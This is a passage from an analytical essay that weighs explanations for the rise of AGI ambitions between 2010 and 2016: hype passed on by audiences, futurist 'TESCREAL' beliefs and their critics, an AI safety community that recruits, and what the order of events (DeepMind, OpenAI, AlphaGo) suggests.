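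Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, pays more attention to the audience, arguing that promoters cannot create hype alone because journalists and ordinary users have to pass it on. His material on ChatGPT covers only November 2022 to August 2024, but the point also holds for 2010–2016. Reporters described a program that reached 75% of a games tester's score as able to beat a professional, and a research grant as a defence against a robot uprising. Bareis also portrays promoters as not caring whether what they say is true, which fits the earlier period less well. Mustafa Suleyman, for example, played down the prospect of AGI at the height of DeepMind's fame.

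The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the industry, asked in 2025 who benefits from talk of AGI, which it called "the argument to end all other arguments". If people believe a technology will solve everything, they can use it to justify almost any harm or expense along the way. The institute's example is Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, who played down the effect of data centres on the climate by arguing that people would not solve climate change by themselves. DeepMind's founders had made a similar argument on a smaller scale in their first business plan, which asked for £2 million.

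AI Now also argues that people frightened of AGI have done as much as anyone to speed it up, by making AI look powerful and worth controlling. Most of its evidence is from 2023 to 2025, plus one sentence from OpenAI's launch, but earlier events offer stronger support. Yudkowsky reportedly introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, and Musk funded OpenAI because he was afraid of what Google might build. AI Now is less accurate when it credits companies "like OpenAI" with reviving interest in AGI in the 2010s by seizing on the term. DeepMind came before OpenAI, whose announcement did not use "AGI".

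In the 2025 article for which he interviewed Legg and Andrew Ng, Will Douglas Heaven compared belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory. He argued that the idea persists for many of the same reasons: believers can adjust it when a prediction fails, and it offers them hope of rescue from the world's troubles. The comparison may help explain why some people kept believing when the idea had little support, but it explains less about how they persuaded others. Some of the scientists who had walked away from Legg later applied to work at DeepMind, and by then they could read its papers and examine its methods.

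### Futurist beliefs

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres begin with motives. On DAIR's project page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they ask, "How did AGI come to be a dominant goal in AI?" They answered in a 2024 paper of the same name. TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping movements. According to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru and Torres coined the term while Torres was preparing a series on eugenics for the site.

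| Movement | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to go beyond their present physical and mental limits |
| Extropianism and cosmism | Humanity should settle space and give rise to new kinds of mind |
| Singularitarianism | People will create superhuman intelligence fairly soon |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason better, as Yudkowsky's online community tries to |
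| Effective altruism | People should use evidence to do as much good as they can |
| Longtermism | Effects on the distant future matter enormously |

Jaiswal (2025) summarizes Gebru and Torres's argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. In their account, eugenicists first tried to improve the human population by controlling who had children. Some twentieth-century eugenicists then developed transhumanism, and from the 1990s new technology raised the prospect of improving people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres see the wish to build a superior machine as part of this tradition, with the same preoccupation with IQ. They also compare the TESCREAL movements to a religion, in which AGI will bring either paradise or the end of the world. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which builds on their work, adds that believers have kept developing AGI despite fearing it could end the world, and that this fear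 has made them want to develop it first.

Altman's reasoning in 2015 was very similar. The funding also fits this explanation. Gebru and Torres name Musk, Thiel, Altman, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz among the wealthy supporters, and by 2016 all five had supported a company trying to build AGI, a group studying its dangers, or both. Legg's forecasts began with a book by Ray Kurzweil. Lawfare's review of a recent book by Adam Becker gives a milder version of the same history, in which Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the novelist Vernor Vinge created a loosely shared vision of AI long before ChatGPT.

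Other important figures do not fit this explanation. Demis Hassabis did not know Kurzweil's books when he spoke at the Singularity Summit, and Suleyman was reportedly "never a believer". Gebru and Torres accept that some people work on AGI without holding these views, but maintain that the views still drive the race. This claim is plausible for the investors of 2010, when a few believers could keep a company going, but much less so for Google's managers or most of the scientists who developed deep learning. *TESCREAL*, a later reference article by Torres, dates the movement's enormous influence in Silicon Valley from about 2015, five years after Thiel's first investment in DeepMind.

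Expectations of artificial general intelligence are linked less strongly to eugenics than to money. An idea's origin does not show why somebody holds it now, and a person can expect machines to think without wanting to breed better humans. Mark Gubrud, who first used the phrase "artificial general intelligence", used it when writing about arms races.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan agrees with part of the argument. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks any delay will lead to deaths, yet both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about most things but share a belief in voting that would stand out to a medieval peasant. But Brennan thinks it is a mistake to treat these shared assumptions as one ideology. Plenty of effective altruists, for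 example, worry about AI without being transhumanists.

Brennan also thinks that the main disagreement is about facts. Somebody who expects AI to threaten everyone's life within 30 years will worry about it whether or not they hold a theory about future generations. This reply is strong in the donors' case, because their grants make sense on ordinary moral assumptions if their forecasts were right. But it doesn't explain where the forecasts came from, and Legg's came partly from a futurist's book.

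Some critics give a simpler reason for rich people's interest in extinction. They argue that wealthy people are unlikely to suffer from AI unless everyone else does first, and therefore overlook harms that fall mainly on minorities. *Views on AI aren't binary* describes this argument in a 2023 account of the quarrel between researchers who study AI's present harms and those who study its future dangers. The argument may explain why Musk and Tallinn funded work on superintelligence before work on biased software. It cannot explain all the grants they supported, which also covered autonomous weapons and legal liability.

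### A community that recruits

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied how people come to work on AI safety. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), they describe an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of deciding what is true. They examine its online forums and careers advice, its forecasting, its research papers, and its prize competitions.

They illustrate how these work together with an imaginary student who wants to use computer science ethically. The student joins a university club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, and takes a job building language models at a technology company while spending evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. Members like this bring the community's ideas into companies, universities and government, and each new job makes the ideas look more established to the next student.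 An idea can reach people this way even if they would reject most of the TESCREAL list.

Early forms of all this existed by 2016, including the forum LessWrong, AI Impacts' collection of predictions and the Future of Life Institute's grant competition. In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky, a member of the community, had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in it, helped DeepMind find funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing Yudkowsky, who wants AI research stopped, but his claim about DeepMind matches Sebastian Mallaby's history.

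Ahmed and colleagues date the major expansion of the AI safety field to 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried gave it large sums shortly before his company collapsed. Their account is also meant to explain AI safety rather than the laboratories, and forums do not explain why Google bought DeepMind. Even within the field, it is hard to tell how many members the community persuaded and how many joined because they already agreed.

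According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside the universities, and may have lost some of academia's strengths by doing so. Earlier, the donors of 2015 and 2016 had been trying, in part, to bring AI safety into universities. Open Philanthropy favoured Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley over MIRI partly for this reason.

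### What the order of events suggests

The explanations make different predictions about timing:

| Explanation | When interest should rise | Who should be interested first |
|---|---|---|
| Technical progress | After a striking result | Specialists who understand it |
| Expectations | After a believable promise, or a rival's investment | Funders and competitors |
| Futurist beliefs | Before any results | People who already hold the beliefs |
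| Community | After people meet or read one another | Members' friends, readers and grantees |

Beliefs and personal contacts explain the first investments in AGI much better than technical progress does. Peter Thiel backed DeepMind and Vicarious two years before the 2012 ImageNet results, and he met DeepMind's founders through the Singularity Summit.

The large companies took up deep learning after the ImageNet result, as the technical explanation predicts, and specialists were among the first to recognize the result's importance. But the companies wanted better speech recognition and image search. Only a few people, such as Google's Larry Page, connected the new methods with AGI.

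In 2014, outsiders such as Stephen Hawking and Musk spoke up about AGI before most leading AI researchers did. If results alone had spread the idea, the researchers should have spoken first. AlphaGo, the most famous result of the period, came too late to explain much of what people credit it with. By the time it beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, the Puerto Rico conference had taken place, the Future of Life Institute had awarded its grants and OpenAI had been hiring for three months.

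Dates can rule out a cause that came too late but cannot prove that an earlier event caused a later one. They can also mislead when some people have private information. As an investor in DeepMind, Musk may have been reacting in 2014 to results that were still unpublished.

DeepMind and Vicarious started out very much alike, and both had money in 2014. DeepMind then produced Atari and Go programs that its rivals could not ignore, while Vicarious produced nothing that attracted as much attention. This rough comparison suggests that people could start an AGI company on belief alone, but that others chose which company to copy partly based on results. With only two companies, though, the difference could also be due to Google's money or to luck.

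Vassilis Galanos, a sociologist then at Edinburgh, argues in *Expectations and expertise in artificial intelligence* that hype about AI moves from one social group to another, often under a new name, rather than simply rising and collapsing as talk of AI winters implies. Interest in AGI moved this way, from a few enthusiasts to investors, then to technology companies and donors, and finally to officials. Each group had its own reasons for being interested, so an explanation that works for one may not work for the next.

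Galanos drew on documents from earlier booms and on interviews with 25 AI specialists in Britain. The specialists were influenced by the excitement around them and also added to it, so it is difficult to treat them as only its victims or only its source. But the interviews took place between 2017 and 2019, when AlphaGo was already famous, and their memories of what they had thought in 2010 would have been as open to distortion by hindsight as Legg's.
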